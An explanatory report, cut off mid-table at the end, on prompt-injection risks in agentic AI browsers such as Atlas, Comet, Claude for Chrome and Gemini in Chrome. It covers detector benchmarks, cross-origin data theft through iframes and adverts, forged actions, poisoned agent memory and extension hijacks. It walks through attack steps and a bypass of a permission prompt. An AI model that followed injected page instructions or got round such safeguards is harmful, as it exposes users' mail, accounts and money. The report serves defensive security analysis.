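Each page comes in four views that match the ways agents read the web: its HTML, a simplified text version in Markdown, the accessibility tree, and a screenshot. Chen and colleagues trained two small detectors, called BrowseSafe-Guard, one for the three text views and one for screenshots. They compared the text detector with 16 other models, most of them general-purpose models that they simply asked to classify each page.

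The table gives each detector's F1 score and false-alarm rate. The F1 score combines the share of attacks the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct (100 is perfect). The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless pages it flags.

| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3 / 1.4% | 93.3 / 7.4% | 93.0 / 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6 / 14.3% | 91.3 / 15.1% | 91.6 / 13.8% |
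| GPT-5.5 | 89.3 / 21.0% | 89.0 / 21.2% | 89.7 / 19.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5 / 4.0% | 84.9 / 3.8% | 84.4 / 4.8% |

On screenshots, BrowseSafe-Guard scored 93.3 with 6.1% false alarms. The best of the four general models tested on screenshots, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 78.7 and flagged 28% of harmless pages. The view also affected which attacks a model detected, even though each view contained the full injection. GPT-OSS detected 74% of attacks in its best text view, but 88% when the researchers counted an alarm in any of the three.

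The benchmark covers dozens of languages and twelve types of website, but Chen and colleagues report detection scores only by view. English dominates, with about 30,000 of the pages and 34,000 of the injections. In roughly a quarter of the pairs, the injection and the page have no language in common, usually because the injection is in English and the page is not. News sites and blogs make up 31% of the pairs, but only 183 pairs involve checkout pages, where a mistake could directly cost money. A good overall score is therefore weak evidence that a detector works well in Thai or on checkout pages.

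A false-alarm rate of 7.4% would also be a bigger problem in real browsing than on the benchmark, because half of the benchmark's pages contain attacks and most real pages do not. If one page in 1,000 contained an injection, then on 10,000 pages in Markdown, BrowseSafe-Guard would catch about 9 of the 10 attacks but would also flag about 740 harmless pages. A less sensitive setting that Chen and colleagues tested would flag only about 90 harmless pages but would catch about 8 of the 10 attacks.

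### Recognising an attack and resisting it

Models often followed injections that they could recognise. The researchers gave 15 models an ordinary task on each attacked page and checked whether they carried out any part of the injected instructions. In 74% of the cases where a model did, the same model had flagged that page as an attack when asked only to classify it. A model's judgement of whether a page is dangerous is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave while working on the page.

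The injections from real websites were mostly weak. When the researchers tried them unchanged against seven models acting as agents, the injections achieved the attacker's full goal on between 0.5% and 4% of tasks. The researchers then gave an automated attacker up to 64 attempts at each task. It started with the original injection and revised the text after each failure, based on what the agent had done. The attack success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant of the seven, and to 95% against Kimi K2.

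An attacker on the open web cannot watch Alice's agent in this way, but can install the same browser, revise the page until the attack works on it, and publish only that version.

Putting BrowseSafe-Guard in front of one agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, helped only a little against this attacker. It lowered the attacker's success rate from 79% to 60% after eight attempts, and from 94% to 84% after 64. The detector also blocked some harmless pages, so the agent completed 91% of its ordinary tasks rather than 98%.

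Perplexity deserves credit for publishing results that count against its own detector. The results suggest that BrowseSafe-Guard is useful against the crude injections now common on the web, since it blocked about 95% of those in the test. It is much less useful against an attacker who keeps trying, and an attacker may well be willing to make 64 attempts to steal the contents of a mailbox.

### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

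In December 2025 the research and advisory firm Gartner published a report called *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*. TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now* quotes the report's three analysts as saying that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future".

Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists several of Gartner's reasons besides prompt injection. An agent might enter an employee's password on a fake website or buy something expensive by mistake. Employees might also tell the browser to complete their security training for them. Better detection of injected text would not stop an agent from buying the wrong thing through faulty reasoning.

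Some in the security industry thought a ban would fail. Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) called it a "futile attempt" to control a technology that had already spread throughout companies. A CIO Influence article on LayerX's tools for controlling AI browsers reported a similar objection, that telling people not to adopt the browsers is "a losing proposition" because productivity always wins. LayerX's product instead keeps agents away from sensitive websites while employees continue to use those sites normally. LayerX benefits if customers reject a ban, but restricting agents this way makes sense because it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

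Gartner intended its advice to last until organisations could manage the risks adequately, and it is unclear whether the firm has revised it since. The findings of 2026 support a narrower version, which is to keep agents out of browsers where employees are logged in to email, code repositories or payment systems. Companies have much less reason to forbid an agent that has no accounts and only reads public pages.

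## ChatGPT Atlas and six other browsers, tested on whether websites stay separated

In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner, two computer scientists at the University of Washington, tested whether seven agentic browsers would still keep one website's data away from another after a web page had taken control of the browser's assistant. They assumed that sooner or later a page could do this, whereas the researchers who attacked Comet mostly wanted to know whether it was possible. In the most powerful mode of ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, Roesner and Kohlbrenner got one website to steal text from another.

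### The test pages

The seven products were Atlas, Comet, Chrome with Gemini, Edge with Copilot, Brave's Leo, Firefox's AI Mode and Claude for Chrome, an extension that adds Anthropic's model to Google's browser. The researchers tested Atlas both as an ordinary chat assistant and in Agent Mode, in which it clicks and types. Firefox lets users choose a chatbot from another company, and the researchers chose Claude.

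The researchers built web pages about a fictional woman's favourite animals and put them on two domains. One page said that she liked cats and contained an iframe saying that she liked horses. A page in another tab mentioned koalas, and a third page mentioned donkeys in a hidden element. They asked each agent which animals she liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the iframe. Other pages had a text box and a password box to test whether the agent could read what the user had typed and fill in the boxes itself.

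A "yes" in the results means that the agent performed the action at least once. When an agent failed, the researchers repeated the request at least three times in new chats. A "no" is still weaker evidence than a "yes", because agents do not behave the same way every time.

The tests also could not always show whether an agent was unable to do something or declined to do it. Only inability would still protect the user after a successful prompt injection.

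Firefox shows the user the prompt it sends to the chatbot, and that prompt contained the outer page's title and text but nothing from the iframe. Copilot in Edge consistently answered as if the page had no iframes, which suggests that Edge leaves them out too. Atlas without Agent Mode is less clear. Its summaries sometimes included an iframe's text in early trials but never did in the official tests, so the model may have received the text and declined to use it.

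### What each browser let its agent do

The table shows how the agents handled cross-origin content, hidden elements and passwords, and whether they typed into a page when the user asked them to.

| Product | Reads iframes from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Reads hidden elements | Reads typed passwords | Types into pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
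| Atlas, ordinary chat | No | Through chat memory | Yes | No | Asks to switch to Agent Mode |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | No | Yes |
| Comet | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | No |

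The four products that read iframes from other origins were also the four that could act on pages, so an attacker who fooled one of them could obtain data and have the agent type it somewhere. Edge blocked Copilot from reading such iframes but let it read several tabs from different origins without asking. Because Copilot could not type into pages, an attacker would have needed another way to get the data out.

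Browsers display passwords as dots so that nobody can read them over the user's shoulder. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome reported the actual characters, which means they were reading the page's underlying structure as well as its appearance. A password that a user had typed but not yet submitted could therefore end up in the model's input.

These results depend partly on the settings. The researchers let Atlas use the user's logins and let Claude act without asking for approval at each step, though both products had more cautious settings. Gemini could not type into pages until Google released a feature called Auto Browse during the experiments.

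### Stealing text through an iframe

Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated the theft on Atlas in Agent Mode, using their own test pages. With a bank in place of the second test page, it would work like this:

1. Alice visits the attacker's page, which loads a page from her bank in an iframe.
2. She asks the agent to summarise the page.
3. The agent reads the attacker's text and the bank's page. The attacker's text contains instructions to include the iframe in the summary and enter the result in a form.
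4. The agent types the summary, including the bank's text, into the form on the attacker's page.
5. The form submits itself and sends everything to the attacker's server.

The same-origin policy doesn't block this attack because the attacker's code never reads the iframe. Once the agent copies the text into the attacker's form, the text belongs to the attacker's origin.

The attack works only if the injection succeeds, the bank lets other sites frame its pages, and the browser sends Alice's cookies with the framed page. Without those cookies, the iframe will show only a login screen. Many sites forbid framing and browsers increasingly restrict such cookies, so Roesner and Kohlbrenner accept that iframes from other sites rarely contain secrets today.

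The attack also worked in the opposite direction, where neither restriction helps. Suppose Alice reads her mail on a website that shows adverts in iframes. The mail page is the outer page, so it loads with her login, and the website's operator chose to include the advert. If she asks the agent for a summary and it follows instructions in the advert, it can copy her mail into a form inside the advert's iframe.

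Atlas seemed to see iframes from other origins only through screenshots, and it did not read anything scrolled out of view. The advert's instructions would therefore have to be on the screen, but Brave had already shown with Comet that text too faint for most people to notice could work.

The researchers did not find a working injection for Gemini, Claude or Comet. They did not try very hard, because they were testing the browsers rather than the models. When they asked each agent to do whatever a page said, Atlas in Agent Mode obeyed and the other three refused. This was a mild test, since the user had told the agent to obey the page, and a refusal doesn't show that an agent would resist a carefully written attack.

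### Forged actions and false memories

An agent that can read another website can often act on it too. An attacker could have it fill in and submit a form on a site where Alice is logged in. Roesner and Kohlbrenner call this cross-origin action forgery. It resembles cross-site request forgery, but SameSite cookies do not prevent it. The agent opens the real site and presses the real button, so the request looks like any other from Alice.

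Claude for Chrome had the most dangerous version of this ability because it could run its own JavaScript in any page or iframe. In a demonstration, text in an iframe led Claude to change the surrounding page, which had a different origin. Claude first asked for confirmation, which the researchers gave, so the demonstration shows what the extension could do after a successful injection, but not that an attacker had found one.

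The other risk comes from memory, because Atlas, Gemini and Comet could use earlier chats when answering questions in another tab. Near the end of the experiments, the researchers asked Comet which animals the woman liked, and it listed seven that it had collected from pages on both domains. A malicious page that claimed she liked another animal might have added it to the list.

Suppose Alice once visited a fake bank site with the agent open. The agent may have recognised the site as fraudulent at the time, but months later its memory may contain only the site's telephone number and not where it came from. If Alice then asks for her bank's number, the agent could give her the fake one. The attacker needs no injection, just a false statement that the agent remembers. The researchers did not carry out such an attack, but they saw Atlas confuse which information had come from which tab.

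An agent's memory can also preserve instructions from a web page. In an example from the University of Washington, a Reddit page tells the agent to post the user's bank number the next time it visits Reddit. The agent might ignore the instruction when it reads the page but follow it later, once it is in the agent's own memory.

### Why OpenAI declined the report

The researchers gave every company more than 60 days' notice before publishing. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent replies that the researchers called thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. Perplexity had not answered when the paper came out but later declined the report too, according to the University of Washington. Anthropic and Firefox had still not replied. Microsoft helped fund the research through gifts, though the paper criticises how Edge handles tabs.

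OpenAI's reason is understandable, because the company has to sort through many reports and a working attack is easier to reproduce than a warning about what might happen. Its Safety Bug Bounty, which rewards outside researchers for finding problems, requires an injection to succeed at least 50% of the time.

But OpenAI had little reason to doubt that someone could supply the missing injection. Users had posted successful attacks on Atlas within days of its launch (Fortune, 2025), and OpenAI had published one of its own in December. The researchers argued that the browser would not contain the damage after such an attack.

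The 50% rule can also understate the danger of a malicious advert. If an advert worked only 5% of the time and 10,000 people asked for a summary of the page it appeared on, about 500 of them would lose data.

### Ways to keep websites apart

Roesner and Kohlbrenner want browser makers to enforce the separation in the software around the model. They list several directions for research, all of which would make agents less useful in some way.

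Firefox gives the agent a narrow, fixed interface to the page. When the user presses a button, the browser sends the agent the page's text without its iframes. An injection can still distort the summary, but the agent has no bank page to copy from and no way to type. This also means it can't fill in a form for Alice.

A browser could also run a separate agent for each origin. The agent on the attacker's page would then have no access to data from the bank's site, but Alice could no longer ask one agent to compare prices at two shops or copy an address from an email into a delivery form. To support such tasks, the browser would need rules for which information the agents could share.

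Another proposal is to let one agent work on several sites but use information-flow control to limit where each piece of information can go. The browser might let the agent copy a hotel's address into a map but not copy Alice's mail into an advert. It would also have to apply these limits to the agent's memory, so that a number from a fake bank site stayed marked as coming from that site. But a summary of ten pages would inherit the restrictions of all ten, so the browser might block something Alice wanted to do with it.

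For the most sensitive actions, the researchers suggest controls that only a person can operate. An agent could prepare a payment but not approve it. This would prevent many forged actions, but Alice would have to be at her computer and check the details, so she could not leave the agent to finish the job by itself.

The browser could try to avoid such interruptions by working out from Alice's request which sites the agent needs. Google has announced something similar for Chrome, called Agent Origin Sets, but the researchers found it unclear how Chrome decides which sites are relevant or whether a malicious page could influence the decision.

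They also want browser makers to agree on common rules, since the seven products treated iframes and tabs so differently that users could hardly know what to expect. Browsers have gone through similar changes before. When engineers began running embedded pages in separate processes, they had to rebuild even find-in-page search so that it would not leak information between them.

The paper recommends that people avoid agentic browsers until agents have such protections. In their online FAQ, Roesner and Kohlbrenner more mildly advise users to proceed with caution, particularly with Claude for Chrome.

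### Logged-out mode and Watch Mode

At launch, the agent in Atlas could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or open other apps and files on the computer, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). These limits protected the computer but did little to protect Alice's accounts, which the agent reached through ordinary web pages.

OpenAI offered a logged-out mode in Atlas, in which the agent browsed without the user's logins. If Alice used this mode to read a malicious page, the agent could not open her mailbox, even if it followed instructions on the page. This was Atlas's strongest protection against account theft, but it was useless for any task that required an account, and the user had to turn it on.

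Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, recommended the logged-in mode only for specific tasks on "very trusted sites". That advice is sensible but hard to apply, because a trusted site can display content from untrusted people. Alice may trust her mail provider, but the page can still show a stranger's email or a malicious advert. Willison complained in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that it was unfair to leave such security decisions to users.

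A feature called Watch Mode was supposed to pause the agent on sensitive sites, such as banks, if the user moved to another tab. The day after the launch, Willison tried it on GitHub and an online banking site, and both times the agent carried on after he switched to another application. OpenAI may have improved it afterwards. Even when Watch Mode works, the user has to notice a harmful action in time to stop it, and an agent can submit a form faster than most people can read it.

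### An automated attacker

OpenAI focused mainly on making the model harder to fool. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the Atlas agent. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever succeeds.

The attacking model writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs a copy of the Atlas agent and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model uses this record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before producing a final version. Outside attackers cannot see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find new attacks before they do.

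One attack began with a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. Other attacks led the agent through dozens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that OpenAI's human testers had not found and that did not appear in outside reports.

OpenAI trained the agent to resist these attacks and released the new model to all Atlas users in December 2025. It also used the records to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the model. But it published no attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer Atlas became. The method only covers the kinds of attack that OpenAI's model discovers, so an attacker could still succeed with a kind it missed.

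OpenAI acknowledges this limit. It compares prompt injection to online scams and writes that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It says it wants people to trust the agent with their browser as they would trust a capable, security-aware colleague or friend. Willison objects that he would lend a friend his logged-in browser only because the friend would face consequences for abusing it, whereas software would not.

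### Lockdown Mode

In February 2026 OpenAI introduced a deterministic defence called Lockdown Mode for organisations, and in June extended it to personal ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that web browsing in this mode uses only stored copies of pages, so ChatGPT sends no live request that could carry data to an attacker. The mode also turns off Agent Mode, file downloads and images from the web.

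This removes a way to send data out, the last of Willison's three conditions for data theft. Willison (2026) approved of the restrictions because they do not depend on an AI system that an attacker could also fool. He added that the need for such a mode implies that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

Lockdown Mode still lets injected text reach the model. OpenAI warns in *Lockdown Mode* that instructions in an uploaded file could lead to a wrong answer, and that data might still leave through connected apps. Company administrators decide which apps remain available, and OpenAI advises them not to let ChatGPT write to an app unless they are sure an attacker could not see the result. For example, a public comment could leak data, as the Reddit reply did in the attack on Comet.

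Lockdown Mode does not help someone who wants an agentic browser, because it works by switching the agent off. OpenAI describes it as unnecessary for most people. People who kept using the agent in Atlas had to rely mainly on the model's training, confirmation requests and their own caution.

### What replaced Atlas

Atlas is no longer supported. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI announced that the browser would stop working on 9 August 2026, less than ten months after its launch, and warned people not to keep using it because it might no longer receive security updates. The reason seems to have been commercial. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, describes a plan to merge ChatGPT, Atlas and the programming tool Codex into a single desktop app.

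The agent now works in three browsers. One is built into the desktop app and doesn't share cookies with the user's normal browser. Another is Chrome, where an extension lets the agent use the user's existing logins. The third runs on OpenAI's servers and can keep working when the user's computer is off.

The built-in browser has a protection similar to the separation the researchers asked for. By default, ChatGPT asks before it uses a new website, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. If a Reddit page sent the agent to Gmail, Alice would see a request for access to Gmail and could refuse. She would not see the request if she had already allowed Gmail permanently or turned requests off. Approval by website also doesn't settle how the agent should treat an advert from elsewhere on an approved page. Unlike the old agent, the new one can download files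 and move between several tabs in one task.

The Chrome extension exposes more. Like Comet's extension, OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* lists permission to read and change data on all websites and to use Chrome's debugging tools. It asks before visiting a new site and every time it accesses the browsing history. OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label on the setting that lets the agent visit any site without asking. Lockdown Mode does not restrict Codex's network access, so turning it on for ChatGPT may not protect work in Codex.

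The remote browser was at first the safest of the three because it could visit only public pages and could not sign in or pay. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* told users that a task would stop if it required signing in or paying. In August, OpenAI added sign-in. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that a second model checks the login page for signs of fraud and that the user's password goes to the browser without passing through the agent's model.

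This protects the password, but an agent does not need the password once the user has signed in. The browser keeps the session's cookies for later tasks, and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* (2026) points out that attacks on AI browsers are dangerous because sessions stay open. Alice can limit the risk by signing in only to the accounts a task needs and clearing the cookies afterwards. The University of Washington ran its tests before OpenAI released any of these replacements, so the results do not show whether the new browsers keep an advert's iframe separate from the mail around it.

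## Gemini in Chrome, with layered defences and attacks through extensions

Google published a plan for keeping adverts and other unrelated content away from its browsing agent before releasing the agent. Gemini in Chrome is a side-panel assistant that answers questions about the open page. In early 2026 it gained auto browse, which lets it click and type on websites. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the defences Google designed for this feature. Parker, who works on Chrome's security team, accepts that a model reading web pages is "inherently vulnerable" to indirect prompt injection. Google therefore put several checks between the model and the browser.

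### Google's layers

| Layer | What it does | Type of defence |
|---|---|---|
| Planning model | Chooses the next action, with training to disregard instructions on pages | Probabilistic |
| User Alignment Critic | Approves or rejects each proposed action | Probabilistic |
| Agent Origin Sets | Limit which websites the agent can use | Deterministic, but a model helps choose the websites |
| Address check | Lets the model open only known public addresses | Deterministic |
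| Injection detector | Looks for attempts to manipulate the model | Probabilistic |
| Confirmation for sensitive sites | Asks the user before the agent opens a site on a fixed list | Deterministic |
| Confirmation for saved passwords | Asks the user before Chrome signs in | Deterministic, if Chrome's own code asks |
| Confirmation for payments, messages and similar steps | Asks the user to approve the step or complete it | Probabilistic |

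The planning model is the part of Gemini that reads the page. Google trained it on known attacks and uses spotlighting to make it favour the user's instructions over the page's.

The User Alignment Critic is a second model, also built with Gemini. When the planner proposes an action, the critic checks whether the action serves the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not the page, so an attacker can't simply write instructions to it on a website. If the critic rejects an action, the planner gets feedback and tries again. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user. The idea comes partly from CaMeL, a defence developed at Google DeepMind.

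Ordinary code keeps the page away from the critic, but the critic's verdict is still a model's judgement. Parker claims only that the critic sees no "unfiltered" web content and that the web cannot poison it "directly". The critic judges the planner's proposals, so a malicious page that has already manipulated the planner might influence the critic through them.

Agent Origin Sets extend site isolation, which runs pages from different websites in separate Chrome processes. Lee, Keum and colleagues argue in *Site Isolation is Dead* that agents undermine this protection because they have to work across sites. Agent Origin Sets address this with two lists of origins for each task. The agent can read pages from origins on the first list, and can also click and type on pages from origins on the second. If Alice asks Gemini to collect ingredients from a recipe site and order them from a supermarket,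 the recipe site can be read-only and the supermarket writable. Chrome would not send the model anything from other origins, including an advert in an iframe on the recipe page.

A gating function must approve each origin before the agent can use it. When the planner tries to visit a new site, a variant of the critic checks whether the site is relevant to the task. The same check applies if a page redirects the agent to a new site, as LayerX's puzzle page did in sending agents to GitHub. Google's first version was simpler than the full design and tracked only writable origins.

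When the model writes a web address itself, Chrome allows it only if the address is already public. This check resembles the one Rehberger described in Google's other assistants.

The injection detector checks every page while the planner is working and can block actions based on a page it classifies as malicious. Parker says it cannot catch everything. The agent "will try to pause" for confirmation before payments and messages, but this may fail too, because software must first detect that the next step is important. Checking a site against the list of sensitive sites, which covers banking and medical sites, doesn't require this judgement.

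Google also runs automated attacks on its own agent using fake websites. It concentrates on attacks delivered through adverts and users' posts, and on those that could steal money or passwords. It pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for breaching the security boundaries. Testing and bounties help Google find and fix weaknesses, but they don't stop an attack in progress. Parker publishes no attack success rates, so outsiders can't tell how often an attack gets past all the layers.

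### A review that redirects the agent to the user's email

Suppose Alice asks Gemini to compare tents at two camping shops and put the best four-person one under £200 in her basket. She is logged in to her email in the same browser. A customer review on one shop's page contains hidden instructions to find a login code in her mailbox and post it as another review.

The planner may ignore these instructions, and the detector may flag the page. Neither defence is certain to work, partly because genuine reviews also contain instructions, such as advice to check the size before ordering.

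If both fail, the planner proposes opening Alice's email. The gating function, Google's strongest defence for this request, should block this because her request only involves two shops. The function doesn't receive the review, so the review can't affect its judgement of whether the mailbox is relevant. Once it blocks the proposal, ordinary code keeps the agent out of the mailbox, even if the review has completely misled the planner.

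If the gate wrongly lets the agent read the code, the address check stops the agent from sending it to the attacker in a web address. But the agent can already type on the shop's website, so neither the address check nor the origin sets prevent it from posting a review there. The critic should reject the review because Alice didn't ask for one, and Chrome may also ask her to approve it.

An attack has to get past all these layers to succeed. If four of them each missed 10% of attacks independently, one attack in 10,000 would get through. But their failures are probably not independent, because Google built both the planner and the critic with Gemini and uses a variant of the critic as the gate. An attack that works on one of these models may also work on another.

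The protection is also weaker if Alice's request involves her email. If she asks for the tent her sister recommended in a message, the agent has a good reason to open the mailbox, and the gate should allow it. Making the mailbox read-only would stop the agent from sending or deleting email, but the agent could still copy a login code from there to the shop, because the design lets data flow from readable origins to writable ones. Only the probabilistic layers would then be left to prevent the leak. A dishonest shop could make the leak harder for the critic to detect by getting the agent to type the code into the shop's search box, since searching looks like a normal part of buying a tent.

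### A product page with false information

An attacker can also give the agent false information while it is on the right website. A seller might describe a two-person tent as suitable for four, or invent a safety recall for a competitor's tent. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) lists spreading false information among the attacks its researchers carried out on several agentic browsers.

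Most of Google's layers do not protect against a false claim on a product page. Spotlighting helps the planner ignore commands, but this page contains none, and the planner cannot compare the tents without using facts from product pages. The detector might catch text written specifically to manipulate a model, but an ordinary false claim looks like any other sales description. The origin sets allow the shop because Alice asked the agent to use it.

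The critic will probably approve too, because the agent proposes adding a tent to the basket, as Alice requested, and the critic can't check the tent's size against other evidence. The critic doesn't see the page, which protects it from hidden instructions but also withholds information it would need to detect the lie.

That leaves Alice to catch the false information. If Chrome asks her to complete the payment, she can look for the tent's dimensions on the product page, but she may not bother if Gemini has already told her that the tent sleeps four. A human shopper could make the same mistake, and the damage is limited to a purchase Alice approved. False information would be more dangerous in a task such as paying an invoice.

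### How Chrome decides which sites are relevant

Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear whether a malicious page could influence Chrome's choice of sites. According to Parker, the gating function doesn't receive web content, but the planner, which proposes the origins, does. A malicious page could therefore cause the planner to propose an extra site, even though it couldn't influence the gating function directly.

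Whether the gate detects an irrelevant site depends partly on how specific the request is. A mailbox has nothing to do with comparing tents at two shops, but if Alice asks Gemini to organise a weekend in Lisbon, it might reasonably need her email for booking details, her calendar, several travel sites and a payment service. The broader the request, the less the origin sets protect her. A stricter gate would protect her better but would more often block a site that the agent needed. Parker says Google expected to adjust the balance after seeing how people used the feature.

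An origin is also a rather coarse unit. The shop's own description of a tent and a stranger's review usually come from the same origin, so allowing the description also allows the review. The planner also has access to pages Alice has explicitly shared with Gemini. If she shared her open email earlier in the session, an attacker wouldn't need the agent to visit that page.

In the University of Washington's tests, Gemini could read iframes from other origins, which suggests that Chrome was not yet hiding unrelated iframes in early 2026. This fits Google's decision to start with only the writable list. The tests don't prove that the gate failed, though, because the researchers asked about information in the iframe, and a working gate might have classified the iframe as relevant.

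### Whether people check what they approve

Google leaves some of the most serious decisions to the user, which works only if people keep reading the approval requests. People pay less attention when requests are frequent, a problem security specialists call approval fatigue.

Suppose Gemini asks Alice for approval ten times a day, and one request in 1,000 results from an attack. She will see a malicious request about once every 100 days, after approving roughly 1,000 harmless ones. By then she may approve requests without reading them.

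Parker does not report how often people approve Gemini's requests, and neither does Berschadski (2026) in *Future Mode Part 2*, a later account of Chrome's defences for businesses. A high approval rate would not prove that people had stopped paying attention, because most requests should be harmless. To measure attention, researchers would have to include some harmful requests in a realistic test and count how many people noticed them. Without such a test, it is hard to say how much protection confirmation adds in Chrome.

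How Chrome asks for confirmation may matter as much as how often it asks. If Alice approves a payment that the agent describes, she relies on the agent's description, whereas if she completes the payment herself, she sees the price and delivery address on the shop's own page. Google uses both methods. Asking only before important steps should also help, although the agent then takes the other steps without her approval.

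An attacker may be able to avoid the permission request altogether. In May 2026 Anthropic updated its Claude extension for Chrome to ask permission for sensitive actions, after researchers showed that another extension could make Claude share a private file and summarise the user's Gmail. According to the newsletter article *open sesame*, LayerX bypassed the update within three hours by switching the extension to a mode called "Act without asking", which gives the user no request to refuse.

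A browser would need something like the separate screen Windows uses to ask for administrator rights, so that web pages and extensions couldn't answer an agent's requests or turn them off.

### Auto browse in 2026

By August 2026 Chrome's history labelled pages that the agent had opened in the background as agent actions. The labels could help Alice find out afterwards whether she or Gemini had visited a site, but her bank cannot see them.

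For companies, Berschadski describes rules that check what the agent does with sensitive data and block forbidden transfers, such as copying financial records to a public chatbot. The agent also gets no more access than the employee using it, but the attacks on Copilot showed that this limit does little against prompt injection.

Berschadski still describes the critic, the origin limits and the pauses before important actions as the core of the design, but doesn't say whether Chrome now keeps a separate list of read-only sites. Berschadski is also more confident than Parker, writing that the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly". A model can only veto a hijacked action if it detects the hijacking.

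Two days after that post, reports appeared that the security company Zenity had demonstrated attacks on Gemini in Chrome and four other agentic products at the Black Hat conference. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough to start an attack, without the victim clicking on anything. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* adds that approval requests did not reliably stop every attack. Zenity had begun reporting the problems to the makers in late 2025 and early 2026, so some of the attacks may have worked only on earlier versions. The attacks are still a reason to doubt that Google's layered defences had solved the problem.

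Michael Bargury, co-founder of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, told Forkast that agentic browsers were "trading away decades of hard-won security engineering for convenience". Google is trying to restore some of that engineering with Agent Origin Sets, so the criticism applies less to its full design than to an agent that can visit any site.

### WebMCP and tools offered by websites

Google is also developing WebMCP, which lets a website offer tools that an agent in the browser can call directly instead of clicking through pages, much as a phone app can offer functions to Siri. A camping shop might provide one tool for searching its tents and another for adding a tent to the basket.

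This can make the agent more reliable, because it no longer has to work out which button to press. But the website supplies the tools' names and descriptions, which the model has to read to know what the tools do. In June 2026, Chrome warned in its guidance that attackers could use such tools to manipulate agents, according to *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* (Montti, 2026).

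A malicious shop could put instructions in a tool's description or results. It could also offer a tool described as a price check that actually places an order. Phone assistants face some of the same risks, but Alice doesn't have to install anything before a website can offer tools to her agent.

Google's December design already separates tool calls that read information from those that change something, and checks whether each call suits the task. A mislabelled tool could undermine both steps if Chrome trusts the website's description. The origin limits would still restrict which other sites the agent could reach, and Chrome could ask Alice before a payment. But if a tool secretly places an order, Chrome would have to detect what the website does when the tool is called.

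### Glic Jack

Google designed all of these layers to stop attackers who try to influence the model. But a flaw called Glic Jack let a browser extension bypass the model and take over the panel where Gemini runs. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the flaw to Google on 23 October 2025.

Extensions are small programs that add features to a browser. Many can change web pages, and an advert blocker can also stop or alter the requests a page makes. Chrome lets an extension do this to the Gemini website in an ordinary tab, where the site has no special powers.

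The Gemini panel loads the same website, but in the panel Chrome gives the site access to powerful browser features so that the assistant can help with files and see the screen. Chrome should have stopped extensions from altering the site inside the panel, but its code failed to do so. An extension with basic permissions could therefore insert its own JavaScript into the panel and use Gemini's privileges.

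Alice only had to install the malicious extension and open Gemini. The researchers could then:

- turn on her camera and microphone without asking her
- read files and folders on her computer
- take screenshots of any website that used https
- display a fake message in the panel, for example to obtain her password.

The last of these is dangerous because the panel belongs to the browser, so Alice has good reason to trust what it displays.

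In this attack, the extension's code used the panel's powers directly, without fooling the model, so Gemini's training to resist injections offered no protection. The User Alignment Critic could not have helped either, because the planner had not proposed an action for it to check.

SANS, a security training organisation, gives the flaw's severity as 8.8 out of 10 and its cause as insufficient policy enforcement in WebView, a component that displays a website inside another program's interface. Google fixed the flaw in early January 2026 by adding the missing rule in Chrome version 143.0.7499.192.

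The attack requires an extension in the victim's browser, which may be easier to arrange than it seems. Unit 42 points out that criminals have published growing numbers of malicious extensions, and have also bought or taken over legitimate ones and sent harmful updates to their existing users. Alice might therefore install a harmless extension and become vulnerable months later without doing anything else.

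### BragJack

Gal Weizman, the researcher behind Glic Jack, then looked for the same weakness elsewhere. In September 2026 the company Forever Security published BragJack, his collection of attacks on five products. According to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026), each browser accepts the model's commands only through a trusted web page, so an extension that could alter that page could send its own commands.

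Yashar and Shelev had only assumed that an attacker controlled such a page. Weizman found a way to get that control with two common extension permissions, one for changing web pages and one for changing network requests.

| Product | What the extension could do | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|
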